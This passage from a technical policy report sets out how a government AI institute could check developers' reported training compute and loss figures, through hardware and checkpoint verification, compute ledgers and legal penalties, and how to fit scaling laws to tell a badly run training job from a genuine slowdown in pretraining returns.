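Casper and colleagues want developers to include the compute used for teacher models and discarded runs, and to justify any exclusions in an itemised report. A test of the scaling law needs only the compute of the finished run, but an itemised report would provide both that figure and the total. It would also help the AI Office interpret the figures it already receives. The EU's guidelines count fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as training compute, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, so a notified total can be higher than the pretraining figure for the same model.

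### Chips, running time and utilisation

A developer that misstates parameters, tokens and compute consistently would pass the 6ND check. The institute can test the total against the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the number format most developers use for training. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 of them would take about 66 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer's records show only 30 days, the run would have needed 88% utilisation, which is implausibly high. If the records show 200 days, the chips could have done three times the stated work, and the institute should ask whether the extra time went into restarts, another job or a failed run.

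The European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe two methods for estimating training compute, one based on hardware and the other on model architecture. Developers may use either, with an error margin of 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. They must also keep records of how they made the estimate, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains, so the AI Office could ask for documents that already exist. The Commission's Joint Research Centre compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. It recommends that developers report both, partly because a large gap can reveal computation that the architecture-based (6ND) estimate has missed.

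This is accurate enough for a study of slowdown. In the example, a 30% error in the largest run's compute changes its forecast by only about 0.01 nats. To hide a shortfall of 0.05 nats, the developer would have to report less than a third of the true compute. Even a rough comparison with the hardware should reveal that.

The chip records also come from the developer, which weakens this check. If the developer rents its chips, an institute could, with the developer's consent, request the supplier's own billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes collecting such records as highly feasible. But each supplier has records only of its own customers, and none has records of chips that developers own and house themselves.

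### Measuring the loss on new text

Small errors in loss matter far more than small errors in compute, so the institute should measure the loss itself. It can do this with checkpoints, the saved copies of the models:

1. On the day each run ends, the developer sends the institute a cryptographic hash of the final checkpoint.
2. The institute collects text that people wrote after the developer stopped gathering training data.
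3. The developer loads the checkpoints on its own server, and the institute confirms that they match the hashes.
4. The institute supplies the text and watches its own program calculate the loss of every model in the table.

The developer keeps the models, but it cannot train them on the institute's text because it has already committed to the checkpoints. The calculation needs little compute. A forward pass uses about two operations per parameter per token, so running ten million tokens through the 913-billion-parameter model would take 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly one five-millionth of the training run.

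The institute has to measure the small models too, because its text may be harder or easier to predict than the developer's. Suppose the largest model exactly meets its forecast on the developer's text, but on the institute's text the forecast from the small models is 2.20 and the largest model's loss is 2.25. The developer's text may have leaked into the training data, or the developer may have picked that text because the result looked good. A changed data mixture could produce the same pattern, so the institute should use several kinds of text. It should also compare the dates of the models' training data, since a model with more recent data has an advantage on recent text.

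A developer that is unwilling to give outsiders access to its checkpoints could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a particular checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor has chosen. The computation these proofs require does not depend on how long training lasted. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes another system, ZkAudit, which lets a developer commit to its training data and weights and later answer an auditor's questions about them. An institute could use something similar to check whether its test text appears in the training data.

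These methods are not ready for the largest models. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed to prove training steps for models of up to 13 billion parameters, about one-seventieth the size of the largest model in the example. The estimates are sums of measurements of individual operations on synthetic data, not measurements from proving a complete training run.

### Repeating a small run

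Checkpoints show what loss a model reaches but not how much compute or data the developer used to reach it. For a small model, the institute can find out by repeating the training. Repeating the smallest run in the table, which used 10^23 FLOP, would cost about $1 million at the prices assumed earlier. That is a little over 1% of AISI's annual budget but a tenth of the US centre's regular annual budget. The retraining would probably take place on the developer's cluster under supervision, because it requires the developer's code and data.

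The repeated run should finish close to the recorded loss of 2.49. It won't match exactly, since chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so the institute needs to know how much the developer's own repeats vary. A clear mismatch would suggest an error in the table or a difference in the recipe.

A match wouldn't rule out a badly tuned small run, because the institute would have copied the bad tuning. To test for that, the institute should also repeat the run with a different learning rate. If the loss falls to 2.45, the original was badly tuned, but the effect on the forecast is small. With E at 1.70, correcting the loss raises the forecast for the largest run from 2.10 to about 2.11, so the bad tuning had made the forecast slightly harder to meet. A badly tuned run at 10^25 FLOP would make the forecast easier to meet, but repeating a run of that size would cost about $100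 million. Repeating small runs also cannot confirm that the large run used the compute and data in the table.

### Re-running parts of a large run

A verifier can check a large run by repeating short stretches of it. CleverHans' *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021) explains the basic method. The verifier starts from a saved checkpoint, repeats the next step with the recorded data and settings, and compares the result with the checkpoint the developer saved after that step. Small differences are normal, so the verifier accepts those up to about one-hundredth of the average difference between two models trained separately with the same recipe.

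*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to enforce rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each run, including its data, code, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would collect snapshots from a sample of chips, ask for the transcript of the run that produced them and repeat parts of the training. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could train models on hidden hardware. The proposal did not solve the central technical problem of proving that a transcript is genuine.

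A developer that controls the starting weights and the order of the training data can make a fake training transcript look convincing, for example by starting from weights that are already close to the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses part of this problem by having the developer hash all its training data and combine the hashes with a random number to produce a seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing even one document would change both unpredictably.

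The verifier recalculates the seed and then tests the checkpoints. A model predicts text slightly better just after training on it, and this advantage gradually fades. For each piece of training text, the verifier calculates

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the training text

If the training transcript is genuine, the model's memorisation of a batch of text should jump at the first checkpoint after it has seen that batch. When a checkpoint looks suspicious, the verifier retrains the segment that led to it and compares the resulting weights with the submitted ones.

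The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and about 8.8 billion training tokens, and the team also tested published Pythia models with up to one billion parameters. The checks detected transcripts that joined two separate runs and false checkpoints made by averaging the weights of real ones. A developer could choose these averages so that the loss curve looked normal, so an institute cannot treat a smooth curve as evidence that the run took place. Using a sample of only 1% of the text, the memorisation test could also detect that a developer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used.

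Secretly added data is harder to detect, because the verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. Retraining a segment reveals the addition only if the verifier picks a segment that contains it. The method can miss a modest addition in a few segments, and a developer might disguise a change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reported. The signal also appears weaker near the end of training. Small additions matter little for a study of slowdown, because a developer would have to conceal a great deal of extra training to remove a shortfall of 0.05 nats.

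Choi and colleagues say their new tests use 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining. For the example's largest run, which cost $1 billion, that is $13 million, more than the US centre's regular annual budget. The institute could test a smaller sample or ask the developer to pay. It would also need access to the data, code and weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets.

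Later work has mostly tried to make such checks broader, safer or less computationally demanding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) extends the approach to everyday model use and non-AI computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes re-running training segments at a data centre that both sides trust, which would reduce the risk of leaks. It rates the feasibility of saving weights on individual chips as medium and estimates that this would take one to five years. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients, the values used to adjust a model during training, and allows for harmless numerical differences. It accepts a run by default and examines selected evidence, because full cryptographic proofs still require too much computation for routine use with large models.

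### Commitments and missing runs

Before a run, a developer can submit a hash of the run's training data, code, settings and planned size. It can submit hashes of the logs and checkpoints during and after the run. If the developer later edits any of these files, the hash will no longer match. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed records that tie a model file to its training data, code, start and end times, and a checksum of its logs. These records would prevent a developer from presenting one run's log as another's. However, a developer could still sign a log that was false from the start, so an institute would also have to repeat some of the measurements or part of the run.

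Some systems combine an early commitment with a proof that training followed it. In the Delft thesis *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a developer commits to its dataset and then proves that it calculated each training step correctly. The method works for linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than language models.

No commitment can show that a developer has recorded every run. A developer could start two large runs, register one and say nothing about the other. Shavit similarly notes that publishing hashes of trained models would not prove that a company had no undisclosed ones. The institute can require the developer to register every run above an agreed size before it starts, and to account for each registration later. This would stop the developer from quietly dropping a registered run that failed, but not from leaving a run unregistered.

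The institute could look for unregistered runs by asking for a ledger of how the developer used its chips. A company running 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. The four runs in the example total 9% of that, and a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take another 8%. The ledger would therefore have to account for nearly all the remaining capacity, including experiments, post-training and serving customers. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could help if they had access to the software that assigns jobs to chips.

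In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) also studied whether outside measurements could reveal hidden computing, by measuring the power use of Nvidia A100 chips. The energy needed for an operation depends on the number format, the values and the voltage, all of which the operator controls. In the worst case, even a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. Under the strictest conditions, which included letting the verifier repeat the declared work, the amount that could not be ruled out fell to 5.9%. The hidden run in the example would use about 3% of the chips' full-speed capacity over a year, so it might go undetected even then.

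The pattern of electrical current is more informative than the total energy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one H200 chip for 23.4 hours and fitted a detector to the periods when the chip was idle or running a model for users. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within a few seconds. But an operator could sabotage the detector by secretly training a model during the reference recording. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold completely concealed one kind of hidden training.

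*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the same problem for a whole facility. Training repeats the same steps at regular intervals, which produces a regular fluctuation in the power supply, but filtering out that frequency removes the signal. Both methods are meant to detect training when the operator has declared none. But AI developers openly train models all year, and neither method would easily distinguish an undeclared pretraining run from a declared post-training run.

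*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes and times for all data entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for the traffic. This could expose undeclared work in a known data centre, but it could not reveal a secret one. Developers are unlikely to accept such monitoring just to help an institute study a slowdown, so a registry and a ledger are more realistic.

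### Penalties for false information

The AI Office has the clearest power to punish a misleading submission. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The fine can apply to incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the developer was only negligent. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists a separate, lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for false information given to national authorities and the bodies that certify AI systems.

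A formal request must warn the developer of these fines, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*, but the developer only has to supply the information the request names. If the AI Office asks only for the final loss of a released model, a developer can leave out a failed run and still give a complete answer. To learn about failed runs, the office would have to ask for every run above a certain size, finished or not, and justify the broader request. It is less clear whether the fines apply to figures that a developer volunteers in an informal discussion.

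In the United States, knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The law covers voluntary and unsworn submissions, so it would apply to an invented loss figure in a table for the US centre. It does not cover honest mistakes, and the government would have difficulty prosecuting a developer for leaving out a run unless the developer had a duty to disclose it or had claimed that the table was complete.

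Britain has no general offence of misleading a government research institute. The Fraud Act 2006 covers dishonest false statements, with a maximum sentence of ten years, but prosecutors must prove that the person intended to gain money or property or to cause someone else a loss. They might be able to prove this if a company misled AISI to get a favourable verdict to show investors. AISI could also sue if it had a binding contract, but under a non-binding memorandum it could do little more than end the partnership and say why.

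An institute can ask a senior executive at the company to sign a statement that the table lists every run above the agreed size, including failed and abandoned ones. In the United States, knowingly leaving out a run would then make the signed statement false. In Britain, the signature would make it harder for the company to claim it had misunderstood the request.

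## Testing the loss data for a slowdown

An analyst can test for a slowdown by fitting a scaling law to a developer's small runs, forecasting the loss of the large run and comparing the forecast with the actual loss. The arithmetic takes minutes on a laptop, but judging how wrong the forecast could be is much harder, and a realistic error can be larger than the shortfall the institute is looking for.

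### Fitting the ladder

The test has five steps:

1. Select the small runs that are comparable with the large one. According to *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, the models in a ladder should normally share an architecture and a training distribution, and differ only in size and amount of training data.
2. Fit the scaling law to those runs, leaving out the large run.
3. Use the fitted law to forecast the large run's loss, with an error range.
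4. Compare the actual loss with that range.
5. If the loss is above the range, look for ordinary causes, such as a badly chosen learning rate, before concluding that the scaling law has failed.

The large run has to stay out of the fit because a formula fitted to all the runs shifts towards its loss, which hides part of any shortfall. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula matched even the largest runs when it was fitted to a full set of runs from the Chinchilla study. When it was fitted only to low-compute runs, it did worse at forecasting runs with up to 50 times as much compute, and its forecasts deteriorated further as the gap in compute grew.

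Many researchers fit the law with a method from Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the Chinchilla paper. A program searches for the coefficients whose predicted losses come closest to the measured ones. It takes the difference between the logarithms of the two losses, z, and scores each run as follows:

score = z²/2, if |z| is at most 0.001

score = 0.001 × (|z| − 0.0005), if |z| is larger

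Large errors count only in proportion to their size, so one odd run can't pull the whole curve towards it. The search can get stuck on coefficients that are better than any similar ones but not the best overall, so Besiroglu and colleagues, who refitted the Chinchilla law, started their search from a grid of 4,500 points.

The fitting method can change the result. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) warns that the search program, the scoring rule and the starting point can each noticeably change the fit. Li and colleagues varied such choices systematically, on both published models and models they trained themselves, and know of no set of choices that guarantees a good fit. An institute should therefore choose its fitting program before it sees the large run's loss, just as the developer should submit its forecast in advance.

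A ladder also needs more than the three small runs in the earlier run table. The simple law, L(C) = E + kC^(−a), has three unknown coefficients, so it can fit three points exactly, leaving no error by which to judge the fit. With losses of 2.494, 2.331 and 2.201 at 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the forecast at 10^26 is 2.10. If the middle loss were 0.01 nats higher, the forecast would fall to 2.07 and the estimate of E to 0.69. If it were 0.01 nats lower, the forecast would rise to 2.12 and the estimate of E to 1.93.

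Some variation between runs is due to chance, because two runs of the same recipe can start from different random weights and process the training text in a different order. Marin trained some of its larger Delphi models several times with different random seeds, which lets an analyst measure this variation.

### A worked example with the Chinchilla coefficients

The coefficients in the earlier example were invented. The 2022 Chinchilla paper offers real ones:

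L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The coefficients are only illustrative here. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated them from models with up to about 16 billion parameters, trained on up to about 500 billion tokens, so a forecast for 10^26 FLOP extends the formula to at least 2,000 times as much compute as any of those models used. The coefficients are also known to be inaccurate.

The first task is to find the lowest loss the formula allows for a given amount of compute, C = 6ND. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the derivation. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves N as the only unknown, and the loss is lowest where a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from its size as it would lose from having less text. At that point

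0.34 × 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.28 × 410.7/D^0.28

Solving this for three amounts of compute gives the following forecasts.

| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Lowest loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 41 billion | 4.0 trillion | 1.911 |
| 10^25 | 117 billion | 14 trillion | 1.845 |
| 10^26 | 330 billion | 50 trillion | 1.799 |

Suppose that the run at 10^26 FLOP reaches 1.820, a shortfall of 0.021 nats. To express this in compute, the analyst can combine the size and data terms into one, which is valid as long as each model has the best split between parameters and tokens:

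L(C) = 1.69 + 0.109 × (C/10^26)^(−0.154)

A loss of 1.820 leaves 0.130 above the irreducible 1.69, so

C = 10^26 × (0.109/0.130)^(1/0.154) ≈ 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The run reached a loss that should have taken only about a third of its compute. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a large model, uses the same kind of ratio to compare model designs and calls it "efficiency gain". The run in this example would score 0.32. One alternative layout in the report scored 0.94, meaning that the standard design would have reached the same loss with 6% less compute, and Microsoft AI considered the two designs nearly equal.

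The loss curve is so flat at this scale that wasting most of the compute can raise the loss by about 1%. Wasting half the compute of the 10^26 run would raise its loss by only 0.012 nats.

If the forecast has an error of plus or minus 0.03 nats, its range runs from 1.769 to 1.829, which includes the result of 1.820. The true shortfall could be as large as 0.051, or the run could have beaten its forecast by 0.009. If the whole error lies in E, the run's effective compute could be anywhere from 8 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The test is inconclusive and does not rule out a slowdown. To do that, the institute would have to decide how large a shortfall matters, then show that the largest shortfall in the error range is smaller.

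An error of 0.03 nats is not unusually large. Besiroglu and colleagues had 240 runs, and their standard error for the irreducible loss, E, was still 0.03. An error would exceed that about a third of the time, and a 95% range would extend about 0.06 nats either side of the estimate. Errors in E matter most for the largest runs, because E makes up most of their loss. Within the range of the ladder, errors in the other coefficients can partly offset an error in E, but they offset less of it as the forecast moves further beyond that range.

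Besiroglu and colleagues' correction would even reverse the result:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

With these coefficients, the lowest loss at 10^26 FLOP is 1.880, so a run reaching 1.820 would have beaten its forecast by 0.060 nats. Its loss would also be only 0.003 above the estimated irreducible loss, which is hardly believable. The two forecasts differ by almost four times the supposed shortfall, although both fits use largely the same training runs. Rounding explains little of the difference, because the unrounded original coefficients give 1.795. Most of it arose because the fitting program stopped too early.

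### Estimating the forecast error

Analysts often estimate the uncertainty of a fit by bootstrapping. They draw runs from the ladder at random, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, then refit the law. Besiroglu and colleagues did this 4,000 times. The spread of the resulting coefficients shows how much the fit depends on which runs are in the ladder.

A fault in the fitting program can also make the bootstrap unreliable. Hoffmann and colleagues' program also stopped early on every resample, so the coefficients hardly moved from their starting values. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* repeated the bootstrap with points recovered from the published chart. The error range for the exponent that determines how fast model size should grow with compute was about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the reported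 width of about 0.001. The central estimate of about 0.50 still supported Hoffmann and colleagues' main finding that developers should increase parameters and tokens at the same rate.

Very different coefficients can fit the same ladder almost equally well, but the fitting program returns only one set, so even a correct bootstrap leaves out this uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published ladders, including those of Llama 3 and Delphi. For each, they collected alternative fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard method's fit, and extrapolated them to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. In the worked example, cutting the compute of the 10^26 run by a factor of 14 would raise its loss by about 0.05 nats, more than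 twice the shortfall.

Some of this disagreement arises because the standard search misses the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that its fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But a better search doesn't remove the disagreement. On an artificial ladder, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of about 75 in their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss.

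They propose calculating the whole range of forecasts from near-best fits. Their program divides all possible coefficients into boxes and works out the smallest error that any coefficients in each box could achieve. It discards the boxes that cannot contain a near-best fit and splits the others into smaller boxes, until it can prove how high or low a forecast could be. For a law with three coefficients, calculating each end of the range took less than a minute. With five coefficients, they didn't have enough computing power for a sufficiently precise answer, so they searched for extreme fits without proving that these were the most extreme. The true ranges for the four ladders may therefore be wider than the ones they found. The method also ignores random variation between runs.

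The formula itself may be wrong. Li, Zheng and colleagues, in *Predictable Scale (Part II)*, report that their more elaborate law, Farseer, fits the data significantly better than the Chinchilla law. *Skaling* (2026) tests another alternative, which adds one exponent to the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

When fitted to the full grid of Farseer runs, the two formulas had nearly the same error in forecasting the most distant runs. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the grid, the Chinchilla law's error on those runs was about six times as large. An institute could run both formulas and treat any disagreement between them as part of the forecast error.

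Standard error ranges are calculated as if the formula were correct, so they tend to be too narrow beyond the ladder. In a simulation in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, ranges meant to have 95% coverage contained all the larger runs' losses only 61% of the time. Containing every loss is harder than containing one, so 61% probably overstates the problem for a single forecast. The paper proposes setting the range from the law's errors on runs kept out of the fit. A 95% range needs at least 19 such runs, and many ladders are too small to set that many aside. These runs should also resemble the large run, which no small run fully does.

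A simpler check is to repeat the forecast one step lower in compute. The analyst fits the law to the runs up to 10^24 FLOP, forecasts the run at 10^25 and records the error. If the large run has ten times the compute of the largest small run, the practice forecasts should also span a tenfold gap in compute. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about a later stage of training, lets readers try something similar. Removing the largest runs from the fit worsens the forecasts at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, and removing more makes the fit collapse.

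### How accurate published forecasts have been

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is the best-known test of a scaling law on a commercial model. OpenAI fitted the simple law, including an irreducible loss, to small models trained with the same methods. It reports that the forecast had "high accuracy" and shows the match in a chart, but gives no figure for the error. Readers therefore can't tell whether the forecast would have revealed a shortfall of 0.02 nats.

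Marin later forecast the loss of the largest Delphi model, which had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, from runs with 300 times less compute. *ArchSpace*, a project that records research on model designs, froze its scaling laws before testing them on longer runs. Its Qwen3.5 runs reached about 130 tokens per parameter, while the longest ladder run of that size reached about 10. They also used a different warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. The table lists the *ArchSpace* (2026) results alongside the earlier forecasts.

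| Forecast | Distance from the ladder | When the forecast was made | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4 | At least 10,000 times the compute | Shortly after training began, according to the company | "High accuracy"; no figure |
| Marin: largest Delphi model | 300 times the compute | Before the run | Within 0.2% |
| Liang: Marin's 129-billion-parameter model | Not stated | Before the run | Loss lower than the forecast of 2.252 |
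| *ArchSpace*: Qwen3.5 runs | About 13 times the tokens per parameter | Law frozen before the test | Every forecast too high, by about 1% on average |
| *ArchSpace*: OLMo3 baseline | Longer training than in the ladder | Law frozen before the test | Within 0.6% |

A forecast as accurate as Delphi's would make even the small shortfall in the worked example obvious. But at a loss of 1.80, a 1% error is 0.018 nats, almost as large as the shortfall. Delphi's forecast also succeeded even though many other fits to the ladder would have given a different answer. An institute should ask for a developer's past forecasts, including the failures, which teams may be less willing to publish.

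The direction of past errors matters too. Marin's 129-billion-parameter model and the Qwen3.5 runs all reached a lower loss than forecast. If a developer's forecasts are usually 1% too high, a run that only matches its forecast has done worse than the developer's past runs suggest it should. The institute should subtract the average past error from the forecast before comparing it with the result.

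### Ordinary causes of a shortfall

If the loss is still above the range, the analyst should first confirm that all measurements use the same held-out text and tokenizer, then look at how the large run differed from the ladder.

The large run may have used far more text for its size than the small runs did. Microsoft AI runs most of its architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter but usually trains its main model at 500 to 1,000. The model in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion training tokens, a ratio of about 1,000. By Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, a model trained at that ratio with 10^26 FLOP would have a loss about 0.02 nats higher than the best possible for that compute. That difference alone could produce the shortfall in the worked example, although with the original Chinchilla coefficients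 it is only 0.005 nats. The analyst can correct for the change in ratio by forecasting loss from parameters and tokens separately, if the ladder covers a variety of ratios.

**Learning rates.** Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 study went wrong partly because it extrapolated from the early part of many runs instead of from finished ones (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Mlodozeniec and Frei mention other explanations from later research, including the length of the warm-up, how the study counted compute and its failure to tune settings separately for each model size. A warm-up with a fixed number of steps takes up more of a short run than of a long one, so it can make the smallest models look worse than they should. This makes the fitted curve too steep and the forecast loss for the large run too low.

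The best learning rate also changes with the length of training. Marin's Delphi recipe multiplies the rate by (2.5 billion/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens. For a run of 600 billion tokens, this factor is about 0.19. A developer that reused a small run's learning rate without such a correction could train its large model badly even if the scaling law still held.

The shape of the training curve can reveal this kind of mistake. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), Qiu and colleagues rescaled the curves of models of different sizes so that compute and loss both equalled 1 at the end of training. The curves then matched almost exactly. When the learning rate declined during training, the curves differed less between sizes than between repeated runs of one size. The curves stopped matching when the researchers scaled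 the training settings badly.

An institute could rescale the large run's curve in the same way and compare it with the small runs' curves. A mismatch would suggest poor settings, but the large run could match and still have missed its forecast, because the rescaling sets every final loss to 1. The comparison requires training logs. It also requires models with a nearly optimal balance of size and training text, so a model trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter might differ from its small runs for that reason alone.

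**Training data.** Changing the dataset can change a forecast substantially. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their coefficients to their own collection of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the law to data from C4, a public collection of web pages, and got an irreducible loss of 1.87 instead of 1.69. With the C4 coefficients, the lowest loss at 10^26 FLOP is 1.93, 0.13 nats higher than in the worked example. Part of the difference may be that some text is harder to predict. If the developer changed its data mixture for the large run, it should repeat at least a few of the small runs with the new mixture so that the analyst can recalculate the forecast.

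Large runs can also exhaust the supply of good text, so that developers have to repeat it. The 10^26 run in the example needs 50 trillion tokens, whereas Microsoft AI used 30 trillion for its main pretraining run. A developer with 10 trillion suitable tokens would have to use each one five times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that repeating data up to four times made almost no difference to the loss, but that further repetition helped less and less. The Chinchilla formula counts repeated tokens as new, so its loss forecast would be too low. To test this explanation, the developer could train its small models on little enough text that they repeat it as often as the large model did.

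**Faults during the run.** A restart or a sudden jump in loss doesn't necessarily explain a shortfall. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that after Marin changed the design of its unstable 32-billion-parameter model, the loss returned to its expected path within about 10 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 6.4 trillion used to train the finished model. The team later found that material from a stored mathematics dataset had contaminated the final phase of training. Such contamination can lower the measured loss, so correcting it might reveal a hidden shortfall.

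An analyst with the full logs can try to find when a slowdown began by forecasting the rest of the loss curve from its early part. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Claude Opus 5 forecast the loss at eight later points in a small Marin run. It gave each point a range meant to contain the true loss 80% of the time, and all eight losses fell within their ranges. If a large run's loss suddenly left such a range, the analyst could ask the developer what had changed at that moment. If it drifted out gradually, that would fit better with repeated data or a poor learning rate.

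### Telling a bad run from a broken law

If none of these causes explains the shortfall, the scaling law may have changed at that scale. Caballero and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), propose a formula for such changes. With one break it is

L(C) = E + bC^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The removable loss shrinks with exponent c₀ well below d, as in the ordinary law, and with exponent c₀ + c₁ well above it. A slowdown therefore corresponds to a negative c₁, and f sets how gradual the change is. Caballero and colleagues report that the formula extrapolates accurately and that a few breaks are often enough to describe the data.

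In the worked example, a sharp break at 10^25 FLOP that halved the exponent from 0.154 to 0.077 would produce a loss of 1.820 at 10^26, but so would an ordinary fault in a run to which the old law still applied. The analyst can't tell the two apart from a single large run, because the formula with one break has six coefficients and only one run lies beyond the break. The ladder would also have shown no sign of a sharp break above its largest run. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that extrapolations from such formulas are inherently uncertain, and that most methods give a single estimate without showing that uncertainty.

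The next large run would provide better evidence. A run at 10^27 FLOP should reach a loss of 1.767 if the first shortfall was a one-off fault, but only 1.799 if the exponent has halved, which is the loss expected under the old law with a tenth of the compute. The difference of 0.032 nats is barely more than the assumed forecast error of 0.03, and the run would cost $10 billion at the prices in the earlier example.

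Records from several developers would help sooner. If three companies with separate software and separately tuned models all fell short of the improvement predicted by the scaling law at about 10^26 FLOP, three unrelated faults would be an unlikely explanation. The shortfalls might still share a cause other than a break in the law, because the companies all use much of the same public text and could all have begun to repeat it. The institute would need to know how often each company had repeated its data to distinguish a shortage of new text from a falling return on compute.

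## What the loss data can show about AI progress

Loss data can show whether pretraining still follows its scaling law. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI systems are getting better at useful work, because test scores depend only loosely on loss and developers now make much of the improvement in their systems after pretraining.

### Five possible results

The table lists five patterns an institute might find when it compares each developer's large run with the forecast for that run, allowing for forecast error.

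| Pattern | What the institute can conclude | Rival explanations | Fact that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer on forecast | The scaling law held for these runs | Pretraining is healthy; or developers set easy forecasts; or those with bad runs stayed away | The institute's own forecasts from the scaling ladders, and a list of the developers that refused |
| One developer short | That run brought less than its compute should have | A fault in the run; or a change in the law at that scale | Whether other developers met their forecasts at the same compute or more |
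| Several short at similar compute | They probably share a cause | Too much repeated text; or a change in the law | How often each developer repeated its data |
| Loss on forecast but abilities flat | Pretraining follows the law, but the models do no better on these tests | The tests are too easy; or post-training is weak; or the lower loss doesn't help with these tasks | How the pretrained models do on harder tests with many tries |
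| No new large run | Nothing about the law at a larger scale | Better returns elsewhere; or a shortage of chips or text; or a failed run that nobody reported | A ledger of how the developer used its chips |

If loss falls as forecast but abilities don't improve, the institute can look for the reason by testing the old and new models as they were before post-training. Suppose the old model solves 30% of a set of hard problems at least once in 100 tries. If the new one solves 50%, it has learned more, and post-training has failed to bring that out. If it also solves 30%, the lower loss probably came from better predictions of text that has little to do with these problems.

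### From loss to test scores

The most optimistic evidence that loss predicts abilities comes from Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three public datasets. Across 17 tests, the average error rate fell smoothly as the loss L fell:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

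Here ε is the error rate of a model with a very high loss, while k and γ set how quickly the error rate falls as the loss falls. Using experiments with one-twentieth of their largest model's compute, Gadre and colleagues forecast that model's loss and then converted the forecast into an error rate. The forecast of the average error rate was off by 0.05% of its true value on one dataset, and by 0.14% and 2.94% on the other two.

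Forecasts for individual tests were far less accurate. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most sensible ending for a short passage, and forecasts of its error rate were off by between 26% and 82%, depending on the dataset. If the true error rate were 40%, a forecast off by 82% would be about 7% or 73%. The forecast of the average also depended heavily on one model. When Gadre and colleagues left a 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the forecast's error rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

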